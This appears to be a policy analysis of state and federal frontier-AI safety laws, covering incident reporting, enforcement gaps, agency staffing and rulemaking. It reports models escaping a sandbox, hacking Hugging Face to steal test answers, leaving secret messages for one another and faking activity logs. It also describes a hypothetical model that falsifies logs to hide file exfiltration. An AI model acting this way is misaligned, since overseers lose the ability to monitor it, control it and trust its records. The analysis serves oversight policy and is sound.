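Suppose a large developer discovers on 1 March that a model its engineers use for coding has been falsifying activity logs to hide attempts to copy files to an outside server. Nobody is harmed. The company must first decide whether this is a critical safety incident. SB 53 treats deception as the July text does, so the behaviour counts only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If the company decides that it does not, it files no report, and no official learns that the company considered the question.

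If the company decides that the incident counts, it has 15 days from discovery, until 16 March, to tell Cal OES. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would also have to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The reporting form has to ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The company may amend its report as it learns more, but does not have to.

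Cal OES must then review the report. The act sets no deadline for the review and gives the office no power to demand the logs or question the engineers. Cal OES may send the report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other appropriate state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The report is exempt from disclosure under California's public records law.

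The public might learn of the incident the following year from Cal OES's annual summary. So few companies are covered that readers could easily guess which one was behind an unusual incident, so the office will have reason to leave out the most informative details.

If the company misses the deadline, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer would face no civil penalty under the act for failing to report, though it has the same duty to do so.

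### What has happened since January 2026

Cal OES has opened a reporting portal under its Cybersecurity Integration Center. On its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, it invites developers and the public to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence. The page quotes the statute but has no guidance on borderline incidents and no information about staff or budget. Cal OES has not disclosed whether it has received any reports. Its first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027.

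Legislators do not seem to know much more. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The hearing was about an incident OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July. The company had been testing its models' hacking ability, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off, inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet access. The models found an unknown software flaw, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

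Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) shows why that reading is plausible. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm, such as a bodily injury, and nobody had been hurt, so only the fourth kind, which involves deception, could have applied.

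The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes evaluations of this sort. Arnold and Llerena think the condition of materially increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

Some of the most relevant evidence came out after Snow had given the state's answer. In late August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation carried out with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That is much closer to deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, though it would still be debatable whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met. Cal OES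 had no power to demand this evidence before it took a position. A spokesperson later told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Even the outside investigation had large gaps. The researchers looked at an 18-day period, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity well before then, in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Other incidents then came to light at Anthropic and Meta, and Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover those either. By 24 August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

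By the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had separately opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law more broadly.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in state court in San Francisco, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations of creating a public nuisance and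 making deceptive safety claims. California's Attorney General could have sued on those grounds before SB 53 existed, so the case provides little evidence about whether SB 53's reporting and penalty provisions work. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### Separating the recipient from the enforcer

The argument that companies will be more candid with CAISI if it stays out of enforcement also applies to Cal OES, but SB 53 gives companies only weak reasons to be open. Cal OES may pass incident reports to appropriate state agencies, presumably including the Attorney General's department, and the act does not stop the Attorney General from using them in court. A careful company would therefore write its reports assuming that the Attorney General will read them.

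The separation could still help with informal contact, since an engineer might explain a failure more frankly in a phone call with Cal OES than with a prosecutor. But neither the reports nor any follow-up is public, so outsiders can't yet tell whether this happens.

Speed is a better argument for using an existing emergency office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect three months later. The state could move that fast because it did not have to create an agency, appoint a director or find secure offices. An emergency office with a cybersecurity centre also has experience handling urgent warnings and sensitive information, which a new AI regulator would have to build up.

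The drawback is that emergency managers and cybersecurity staff may not be able to tell whether a model's behaviour points to a much greater danger. Cal OES has begun to hire people who know the field, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). But identifying a deception incident, as the term is defined, requires a technical judgement about catastrophic risk, and one or two specialists would struggle to make it from a developer's short statement.

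California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, may never see the technical information that developers redact from their published documents. Developers must keep the unredacted information for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send it to any state body, so the Attorney General has to know enough to ask for it.

It is also unclear whether the Attorney General can see the internal-use summaries. The clause that lets Cal OES share information covers incident reports and employee reports but not the summaries, and another clause restricts reports about internal use to personnel with "a specific need to know". A court might decide that someone investigating a violation has such a need. The act would be easier to run if it made this clear, because the Attorney General is supposed to penalise large developers that fail to send a compliant summary, and can hardly judge whether a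 summary complies without reading it. Arnold and Llerena also criticise such limits, because they expect internal-use assessments to contain some of the information most relevant to national security, which is of little use to the federal government if a state agency cannot pass it on.

No California body has the job of checking whether developers' published frameworks and transparency reports are true. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework, but only after someone notices the problem. Employees may report problems, and outside researchers may find some. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, in which companies design their own safeguards and government bodies check their claims. So far the state has relied on those claims much more than it has checked them. Ziosi and colleagues also say that California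 needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

The Hugging Face case does not settle whether separation is a good idea. If the Attorney General had been the recipient, the same narrow definition would have applied, and OpenAI would have had the same grounds for not reporting. The damage came mainly from that definition and from Cal OES's lack of power to find out more. But separation made that lack of power a worse problem, because Cal OES had to say whether the law applied without the subpoena power that the Attorney General's office had.

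### New York's regulator and Illinois's audits

New York gave the work to a regulator. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General and the state's emergency services division. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the Legislature would amend it, and the amended act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS). Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to the new office, which will also write rules, publish an annual report and charge developers for its costs. The Attorney General will still bring the lawsuits. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

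DFS mainly supervises banks and insurers, which has given it experience examining companies that are reluctant to disclose their problems. Its cybersecurity rules already require financial firms to report serious incidents within 72 hours. DFS will have to hire people who understand frontier models, as will Cal OES, but only DFS will be able to clarify the law through rules when a new kind of incident exposes a gap.

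New York has therefore kept the recipient separate from the litigator while giving the recipient much more to do. The July text divides the work between the Under Secretary and the Attorney General in much the same way, and the first evidence on how well this works will come in 2027. The drawback is a slower start, since New York's law takes effect about a year after Hochul signed it.

Illinois's SB 315 addresses verification more directly by requiring independent audits of large frontier developers, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state therefore does not need to employ all the technical experts, but someone in government still has to read the audits and act on them. Employees can also report concerns to the Illinois Attorney General's hotline, which gives the enforcer a source of information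 besides the companies' own filings.

In other respects the three laws are very similar, with definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms that MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes as nearly identical. Arnold and Llerena find that all three define a critical safety incident the same way, so California's trouble with the Hugging Face attack could recur in the other two states. New York's office may be able to reduce the problem through its rules, but it cannot change the statute.

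OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks and cites similar bills in states such as Michigan and Massachusetts. But even with similar duties, a developer can have to use several portals, meet several deadlines and answer several offices about the same event.

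### What a federal law could borrow

SB 53 could reduce that duplication by letting Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.

A developer that wants to use the substitute notifies Cal OES. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting California's incident reporting requirements, and failing to meet it counts as a violation of California's act. California's Attorney General could therefore sue a large developer that ignored its federal reporting duties, even if federal officials did nothing. If the federal standard later becomes too weak to qualify, Cal OES must withdraw the designation.

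The July text's reporting rules would probably qualify, since they set a 72-hour deadline and cover weight theft and loss of control even when nobody has been injured. But that version would displace California's incident reporting law, leaving no state rules for the federal ones to substitute for. The clause would be more useful under the November revision, to the extent that California's reporting duties remained in force alongside the federal ones. It is still uncertain how the clause would interact with federal efforts to override state laws, and KPMG (2026) says it is unclear whether the option to defer to federal standards would reduce the risk of a challenge.

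The clause covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports under California's rules and send Cal OES their internal-use summaries. The clause also lets a federal standard qualify even if it does not require developers to report to California, so the state could lose its own copy of the incident reports. The July text would partly solve this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive them, but in California, Cal OES reviews incidents. Congress could have the federal agency forward each report to whichever office a state names. It could also let the agency accept a state filing that contains everything the federal form requires.

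California's experience also suggests changing how the July text divides the work. The Under Secretary should have to send the Attorney General a suspected violation together with the unredacted filings and the staff's technical assessment. Otherwise federal lawyers, like California's, could have to work out what evidence to ask for without having seen it.

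## What staff and money the office would need

The Under Secretary would send technical assessments to the Attorney General and would need staff to write them. Most of the Commerce Department employees who could do so are at CAISI, which has a small budget and has recently lost two of its best-known staff.

### CAISI's budget, pay and departures

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the budget year that ended on 30 September, according to Roll Call. Congress had set the same limit for fiscal 2024, the centre's first budget year. The Biden administration asked for nearly $50 million for fiscal 2025, but Congress passed a full-year stopgap law that held most agencies near their 2024 levels. CAISI's budget therefore hardly changed while the models it tests became far more capable.

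If one technical employee costs $300,000 a year, counting salary, benefits, office space and equipment, the full $10 million would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing or secure rooms. CAISI can expand its staff slightly by borrowing researchers from the rest of NIST.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping senior people. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left in February 2025. Chris Fall, whom the administration chose as director in April 2026, left within months. Paul Christiano, who had joined as head of AI safety in 2024, left around the same time. At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and few people with that background have worked for the government. A new regulator that planned to rely on CAISI in its first year would be depending on an office that had just lost its director and its most prominent scientist.

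Pay is part of the problem, because ordinary federal salaries for specialists stop at just under $200,000 in 2026, while the leading AI companies pay senior researchers several times that once shares are included. Congress can allow exceptions, and the House Science Committee's H.R. 9363 would let the Secretary of Commerce hire up to 15 technical experts for the centre outside the usual rules, at up to the Vice President's official salary rate of about $290,000. This would narrow the gap but not close it. Some people will accept a large pay cut to do this work, but many of them will stay only two or three years, so the office has to plan for constant rehiring.

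### What the bills would provide

The same two sponsors have put very different sums on paper in the space of two months.

| | June draft | H.R. 9363 | July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money authorised | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | None |
| Work it would fund | CAISI's voluntary work, plus the disclosure and verification rules | CAISI's voluntary work only | n/a |
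| Special hiring authority | Yes, with no limit on numbers | Yes, for at most 15 people | None |
| Fees | Large developers and IVOs, up to the full cost of the work | None | Large developers, for the cost of registration only |

Obernolte thinks $20 million is too little. At the June committee meeting on H.R. 9363, he offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the limit of 15 experts, then withdrew both. He conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure. Four weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the July text, which authorises no money.

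An authorisation sets out what Congress may spend on a programme, but the agency gets nothing until Congress passes a separate appropriation, which is often much smaller. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, and Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion. Congress can also fund a programme that has no current authorisation, although House rules let members object. The missing authorisation in the July text is therefore a less serious problem than it sounds. The missing hiring authority is more serious, because without it the office could pay only ordinary federal salaries, however large its appropriation.

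Timing could be a bigger problem than either. If Congress passed the bill next spring, the 180-day period for issuing the first rules would begin midway through fiscal 2027, which started in October 2026, with no money set aside for the office. Commerce would have to move money from other programmes, usually with the agreement of the appropriations committees, or lend the Under Secretary staff. Stopgap funding laws make this harder because they normally forbid agencies to start new programmes. The simplest fix is to put a start-up appropriation in the bill. Trahan could add one, along with hiring terms, to the full text of the November revision, which was still to come when she released the summary, according to Targeted News Service.

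### Who pays

The July text would charge developers for only a small part of the office's cost, leaving taxpayers to cover the rest. Its fee clause covers the expense of "administering this subsection", meaning the registry of large developers, which is a short form and a published list. If each registration took eight hours of staff time, 21 developers would each owe about $1,600 a year. The clause also doesn't say the office can keep the money, and federal agencies normally have to pass such receipts to the Treasury.

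The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges broader fees because the law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. In 2025 it charged more than $5 million a year for each operating power reactor, and billed companies just over $300 an hour for individual reviews. But Congress appropriates the NRC's budget every year and the fees repay the Treasury, so a hostile appropriations committee could still cut the budget even though the industry pays for most of it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has more freedom because it is funded by charges to those banks and needs no appropriation.

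The June draft was closer to the bank model, because CAISI could have spent its fees "without further appropriation". But CAISI would first have had to set the fees through a full rulemaking, so it would have needed ordinary funding to get started. It could also have spent the fees only on a list of duties that included overseeing IVOs but did not mention receiving incident reports. The whole arrangement, including the hiring authority, would have expired three years after enactment, which could have made it harder to recruit people from AI companies.

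A regulator funded by 21 developers may hesitate to offend the largest of them. Congress can reduce that risk by setting the total they pay and dividing it among them with a formula, based for example on each company's AI spending, so that no enforcement decision changes what anyone owes. A $20 million office would cost each developer a little under $1 million a year on average, which would not be a serious burden for companies that had each spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

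### How many people the work would take

Obernolte was right that nobody knows the correct figure, but the duties in the July text are specific enough for a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that there are six very large developers and 15 others in the large tier. It assumes that each very large developer publishes six transparency reports a year, because it often adds features that require a new risk assessment, and that each of the others publishes two. It also assumes that developers report 40 incidents in total and members of the public report 500, most of which staff can dismiss quickly. It leaves out the few transparency reports that the bottom tier would add.

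| Filing | Number a year | Hours to review each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 21 | 80 | 1,680 |
| Transparency reports | 66 | 40 | 2,640 |
| Compliance audits | 21 | 60 | 1,260 |
| IVO assessment reports | 12 | 150 | 1,800 |
| Quarterly internal-use summaries | 84 | 20 | 1,680 |
| Incident reports from developers | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Incident reports from the public | 500 | 1 | 500 |
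| Registrations | 21 | 8 | 168 |
| **Total** | **765** | | **11,328** |

The hours are guesses at how long a specialist would need to read each document closely, compare it with earlier filings, question the developer and write up the result. An employee has about 1,500 working hours a year after leave, training and meetings, so reviewing all the documents would take fewer than eight full-time staff.

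That is surprisingly few staff, and the office could meet its legal duties with even fewer. The July text expressly requires the Under Secretary to review only the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers submit. On these assumptions, two or three people could do that, so an administration that wanted a weak office could run one without breaking the law.

Most of the staff would do work that hardly depends on the number of filings. A reasonable allowance is eight people to write and update rules, six to license and supervise IVOs, six to run the secure systems and records, five lawyers to prepare referrals and emergency orders, and six for management, hiring, and dealing with Congress and the states. The July text does not require a round-the-clock duty officer, but an office that receives reports of stolen model weights should have one. Covering that post for all 8,760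 hours of the year takes another six people. These 37 people bring the office to about 45.

The next table changes the assumptions one at a time, keeping the 37 fixed posts and the cost of $300,000 per person.

| Case | Staff | Yearly staff cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 45 | $13.5 million |
| Every review takes half as long | 41 | $12.3 million |
| Three times as many transparency reports | 48 | $14.4 million |
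| Twice as many developers | 52 | $15.6 million |
| Three major incident investigations a year | 57 | $17.1 million |
| Staff rerun important safety tests and check the IVOs' evidence | 64 | $19.2 million |
| Twice the developers, six investigations, and the extra checking | 115 | $34.5 million |

Doubling the number of developers adds only seven people. The cost rises much faster if the office checks what developers submit instead of accepting it. In the investigation case, we assume eight people work on each serious incident for six months, which seems modest for something like the Hugging Face attack. The checking case allows 400 hours per transparency report instead of 40, and 600 hours per IVO report instead of 150. Congress's decision on whether staff should repeat a developer's tests could change the office's budget more than its choice of revenue thresholds.

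How much of that checking the government needs to do depends partly on how good the private assessors are. The government should be able to do some of it regardless, because an office that never tests anything will struggle to judge whether an IVO has tested well.

The office would also have to pay for computing time to rerun tests, particularly when a model has to work through long tasks many times, and for accredited rooms for reading classified or highly sensitive material. Allowing $5 million to $10 million a year for both would bring the cost of the 64-person office to between $24 million and $29 million. That is more than twice CAISI's entire appropriation for fiscal 2026, so CAISI could not cover the cost by cutting its other spending. The $100 million in the June draft would have covered it and left plenty to expand CAISI's own testing.

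The office can hire in stages, because frameworks, audits and IVO reports would not arrive for at least a year. For the first six months it mainly needs about 20 people who can write rules, design secure systems and say what a competent risk assessment looks like. Several will need security clearances, and a new top-secret clearance often takes longer than the 180 days that the July text allows for the rules. The first recruits will therefore have to include people who already have clearances. Commerce's export control bureau, which handles classified material, could lend some of them and perhaps a secure room.

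### What Britain and the European Union spend

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest foreign equivalent of CAISI, since it tests models and has no power to regulate. In 2025 its annual budget was about £66 million (nearly $90 million), roughly nine times CAISI's, and it had more than 100 technical staff. That year it advertised jobs for research scientists and engineers at salaries between about £65,000 and £145,000.

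The top of that range is roughly the ordinary US federal pay ceiling. Britain therefore built a much larger testing body without paying much more than the US government already can, which suggests that pay alone doesn't explain CAISI's size. Recruitment was easier in London because salaries outside the biggest laboratories are lower there than in San Francisco. But the institute also had steady funding and could offer researchers many colleagues in their own field, and special pay rates for 15 people would not give CAISI either of these.

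The European Union's AI Office is more like the proposed American regulator. It oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. It started in 2024 with about €47 million, mostly moved from existing programmes, and had more than 125 staff in 2025. Many of them worked on research funding, industrial policy and international relations, so considerably fewer supervised the most capable models. The office hired many technical specialists on temporary contracts under EU pay scales. Entry grades paid roughly €50,000 a year before allowances, although EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries.

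An American office of 45 to 64 people would not be excessive compared with either body. Its job would be narrower than the AI Office's, and the British budget suggests that serious testing costs far more than reading filings. If Congress wants the government to test every important model itself, it should expect a budget closer to Britain's than to the estimates above.

### Borrowing people and tools

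The quickest way to staff the office is to borrow people from other federal agencies. These people already have clearances, know how to write rules, and have no commercial conflicts. But the lending agency loses their work, and moving five specialists out of CAISI might severely weaken the testing that the new office would want to rely on.

Universities, state governments and many non-profits can also lend staff to federal agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, usually for up to two years, extendable to four. Companies can't use that law, but Congress seems open to borrowing industry staff in other ways. H.R. 9363 calls for yearly recommendations on "temporary rotational assignments" from other departments and from "non-governmental entities", which could include AI developers.

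An engineer on loan from a developer would know where safety reports tend to be vague, but would later return to a company whose competitors' unredacted filings are held by the office. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own or their employer's financial interests, but in an industry with half a dozen leading firms, a decision about one affects all the others. People on loan from developers should therefore stay away from filings, licensing and enforcement, which leaves them a fairly small role in training staff. Outright hires are safer because they have no employer to go back to, but they may still hold shares in a developer, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

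Contractors can start sooner than new employees and leave when the work ends, which suits building a filing system or helping with one large investigation. They can't make policy or licensing decisions, which federal rules reserve for government officials. Congress should also say whether a contractor's staff can count as people with a "specific need to know", since only those people may read incident reports and internal-use summaries under the July text. Conflicts of interest are a more awkward problem, because the firms with the right skills are the ones developers hire for audits and safety tests. A contractor should have to disclose those clients and should never review a filing from any of them, even if this rules out the best-qualified bidder.

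Paying the national laboratories for staff time would be the fastest way to get classified testing. The laboratories charge other agencies the full cost of the work, which will usually be more than a federal employee's salary and benefits. They also have partnerships with the companies they would test. For example, OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to make its models available to researchers at the laboratories. To address this conflict of interest, the office could choose the tests itself and exclude laboratory staff from the case of any developer they work with.

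AI could do much of the first reading. A model can compare this year's framework with last year's line by line, check a report against the list of required topics, and find places where an audit and an incident report disagree. The July text helps a little by requiring developers to supply parts of their transparency reports in machine-readable form. But reading already takes relatively few staff, so halving every review time in the estimate saves only four people. AI would help much more if it reduced the work of rerunning safety tests, which is what the extra staff are for.

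The best AI models for reviewing filings come from the companies under review. A model could treat its maker's filings leniently, or a rival's harshly, even if nobody intended this. The office should use at least two models from different developers and never rely on a model to judge the company that made it. It should run them on computers that the government controls, because it should not send one developer's confidential incident reports to another developer's servers. Filings can also contain wording that causes a model to miss a problem, whether or not the developer intended it. Staff can measure how often this happens by including altered documents with known omissions among the filings. They should still read every serious incident report themselves.

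## How the agency would write the rules and handle the filings

The July text requires the office to write three sets of rules within 180 days, covering framework content, IVO licensing and modifications. The office would have to finish these rules before it had any filings to read.

### What the rules have to settle

The framework rules matter most. The statute lists nine topics that a framework must cover, but for each it requires only "information relating to how such developer carries out" the work, which a few general sentences might satisfy. The Under Secretary's rules must address all nine topics and could require much more detail, such as the name of each test and the score at which the developer would hold a model back. It is less clear whether the rules could set that score. The sponsors call the rulemaking power narrow, and Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as having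 no binding federal safety standards.

The IVO licensing rules are the longest of the three sets. They are also the least urgent, because no developer has to hire an IVO until a year after the first IVO with capacity gets its licence. A later deadline for these rules would free staff to work on the other two sets.

The rules on modifications have to fix a circular definition. A substantial modification is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. If a developer lets an existing model operate its users' computers but decides that the change needs no assessment, it owes no new transparency report, and nobody outside the company learns how it reached that decision. The rules could close this gap by listing changes that always count, such as releasing weights, letting customers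 fine-tune the model, and giving it new ways to act on outside systems.

The definition also leaves out further training, although developers often retrain a model and keep selling it under the same name. The rules should therefore specify when more training makes a model "new". Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A rise in scores on dangerous-capability tests would be a better trigger than compute, since a fairly small amount of training can add a lot of capability.

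For frameworks, a material modification means only a "significant change". A workable criterion would cover any edit that lets the developer release a model the previous version would have blocked.

The Under Secretary may also write rules on filing formats, redactions and how state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, but doesn't have to. Leaving the sign-up rules optional looks like a mistake. Only an attorney general who has signed up can sue, and states sign up "pursuant to the regulations", so an Under Secretary who never wrote those rules might shut the states out of enforcement altogether. Congress should give the sign-up rules a deadline too.

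### Whether 180 days is enough

The agency has to follow the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 for all the rules. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone can send written comments. The agency then publishes a final rule with an explanation that answers the significant objections. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. A court can strike it down if the agency ignored a serious objection.

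The White House budget office also reviews significant rules, once before the agency proposes them and again before it issues the final version. Each review can take up to 90 days, so two full reviews alone would use up the 180 days. The office also has to clear any form that an agency sends to ten or more companies.

A schedule that met the deadline might allow 45 days for drafting, 30 for the first White House review, 30 for comments, 45 for revisions and 30 for the final review. These steps would take exactly 180 days, assuming the Under Secretary starts work on the day of enactment and nothing goes wrong.

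Comparable rules have mostly taken far longer.

| Rule | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on disclosing cyber incidents | Proposal in March 2022 | Final rule in July 2023, 16 months after the proposal |
| Treasury rule for a registry of company owners | Law of January 2021 with a one-year deadline | Final rule in September 2022, after 21 months |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rule on reporting cyber incidents | Law of March 2022 | Proposal in April 2024; the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule |
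| Homeland Security rule on chemical plant security | Law of October 2006 with a six-month deadline | Interim rule in April 2007, after six months |

The chemical rule was quick because Congress told the department to issue an "interim final" rule, which can take effect while the agency is still considering changes. The July text contains no such instruction. An agency can skip advance comment if it has "good cause", but courts have generally refused to accept a statutory deadline alone as good cause.

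The SAFE AI Act has the opposite problem. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which they call "a very, very long wait". Going by the table, 18 months is realistic for a full rulemaking. Congress could avoid most of the wait by ordering interim rules on frameworks and modifications within 6 months and final rules within 18.

If the agency missed the deadline, an affected company or advocacy group could sue, and the court would probably set a new timetable. Large developers would still have to meet their own deadline, so they might have to write their frameworks with only the nine topics as guidance.

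### Promises precise enough to enforce

The ban on breaking a published framework and the yearly compliance audit both depend on how the developer words its promises. Suppose a framework contains this one:

> We will carry out appropriate testing for biological risks before deploying our most capable models, and will apply safeguards commensurate with the results.

It would be nearly impossible to prove that the developer had broken this promise, because the developer decides which tests are appropriate, which models are the most capable and which safeguards are commensurate. A version that an outsider could check might read as follows, with an invented test and invented numbers:

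> Before we give anyone outside the company access to a frontier model, we will run Test B at least 500 times on the final version with its output filters switched off. If the model completes more than 20% of the tasks, we will not release it until an outside team has spent 200 hours attacking the filtered version without getting a complete answer to any task. Our head of safety will sign and date a record of the results before release.

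A few records would show whether the developer kept this promise. The test log gives the date, the number of runs and the score. A cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of a file, shows whether the developer released the same weights it tested. The outside team's timesheets and transcripts document the 200 hours. Server logs show when the first customer got access. If that happened on 3 May and the head of safety signed on 5 May, the developer broke its promise, and an auditor could establish that without knowing any biology.

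A precise promise can still be a bad one, because Test B might be too easy or the 20% threshold too lenient, and it takes an expert to tell. Tests also go out of date quickly as models improve, so a developer would have to revise its framework often and publish a justification for each material change.

A bigger difficulty is that punishing broken commitments gives developers a reason to make vague ones. A careful company lawyer would replace "500 times" with "appropriate testing". The minimum requirements are the best remedy because they apply to every large developer, so none gains by being vaguer than its rivals. They could require each commitment to state what triggers it, what the developer will do and by when, who is responsible, and which record will show that it was done.

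### Registration and filing

A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, its US offices and three contacts. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did at any time in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must name only owners of 50% or more, so a company that listed its shares would have far less to disclose. The ownership details could help the agency spot an auditor or IVO with a financial tie to the developer.

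The statement doesn't have to list the developer's models, and developers in the bottom tier don't register. The agency would therefore have no official list of frontier models to compare with the transparency reports on developers' websites. The registration form should ask for each model's name and a link to each published document, and Congress should require developers in the bottom tier to file a short version of the form.

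The machine-readable requirement is also unclear, because it applies to "the summaries described in this subsection", but the subsection describes a report and no summaries. The agency could fix this in its format rules by requiring a data file with the same fields for every test: the model version, the test and its version, the date, the number of attempts, the score, the developer's threshold and who ran the test. Staff and outside researchers could then compare developers on the same test, or notice when a test in one report is missing from the next.

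The agency would also hold incident reports, internal-use summaries, IVO reports and unredacted copies of everything that developers had redacted. Spies and thieves would have good reason to want these files. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held security plans companies had filed for their chemical plants under the programme that produced the six-month rule. CISA found no evidence of data theft, but it had to warn companies that the hackers might have seen their data.

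An AI office could reduce the risk by moving filings off internet-connected systems as soon as they arrive and logging everyone who opens them. It could also avoid collecting material it only needs to read once. The July text lets the agency see an IVO's supporting material on request, and staff could often read it at the developer's office without taking a copy.

### What the public would not see

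A developer can redact its framework, transparency report or audit to protect a trade secret, its cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the original for five years. Risk-prevention mechanisms are the broadest of these grounds, because a safety framework mostly describes such mechanisms. The agency should use its optional rules to require developers to explain how publishing each passage redacted on that ground would help someone defeat a safeguard.

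Redactions in IVO assessment reports must meet a stricter standard. The permitted grounds are similar, with personal privacy added, but redactions may go only as far as is "reasonably necessary". If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and can read the original in private. The July text doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds that the redaction is too broad. Publishing an over-redacted report would apparently violate the disclosure duty, so an attorney general could sue, but an express order to republish within, say, ten days would be simpler.

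No such review exists for frameworks, transparency reports or compliance audits. Even for assessment reports, researchers and journalists can't start a review, though they are probably the most likely to notice a suspicious gap. The agency could invite their complaints and take up the better ones itself.

| Document | What the public sees | What the agency sees |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report | Everything except redactions | Unredacted copy if the developer redacted anything |
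| Compliance audit | Summary and redacted report | At least the redacted report |
| IVO assessment | Summary and redacted report | Full report, and supporting material on request |
| Transparency report for a confidential release | Nothing until the first ordinary release | Full report |
| Incident report | Nothing | Full report |
| Internal-use summary | Nothing | Full summary |
| Registration statement | The developer's name on a list | Full statement |

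As the table shows, a developer that supplies a model under secrecy obligations, for reasons of security or national security, can send its transparency report only to the Under Secretary. If the model never goes on ordinary sale, the public may never learn that it exists.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone obtain federal records unless an exemption applies. The July text exempts IVO assessment reports and their supporting material, but not incident reports, internal-use summaries or unredacted frameworks, which are at least as sensitive. The agency could usually withhold those as confidential business information, but it might have to defend each refusal in court. A company worried about disclosure would put less in writing.

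The exemption also has a technical flaw. Since 2009, FOIA has required new secrecy laws to cite its exemption paragraph specifically, but the July text cites only the act as a whole. A court would probably honour the exemption anyway, because the intent is obvious. In a few words, Congress could fix the citation and extend the clause to incident reports, while leaving the agency free to publish anonymised lessons from those reports.

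### Thresholds that only go up

The Under Secretary cannot lower the coverage thresholds. This conflicts with the law's own criterion that the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The biennial review need only cover "whether an increase is warranted".

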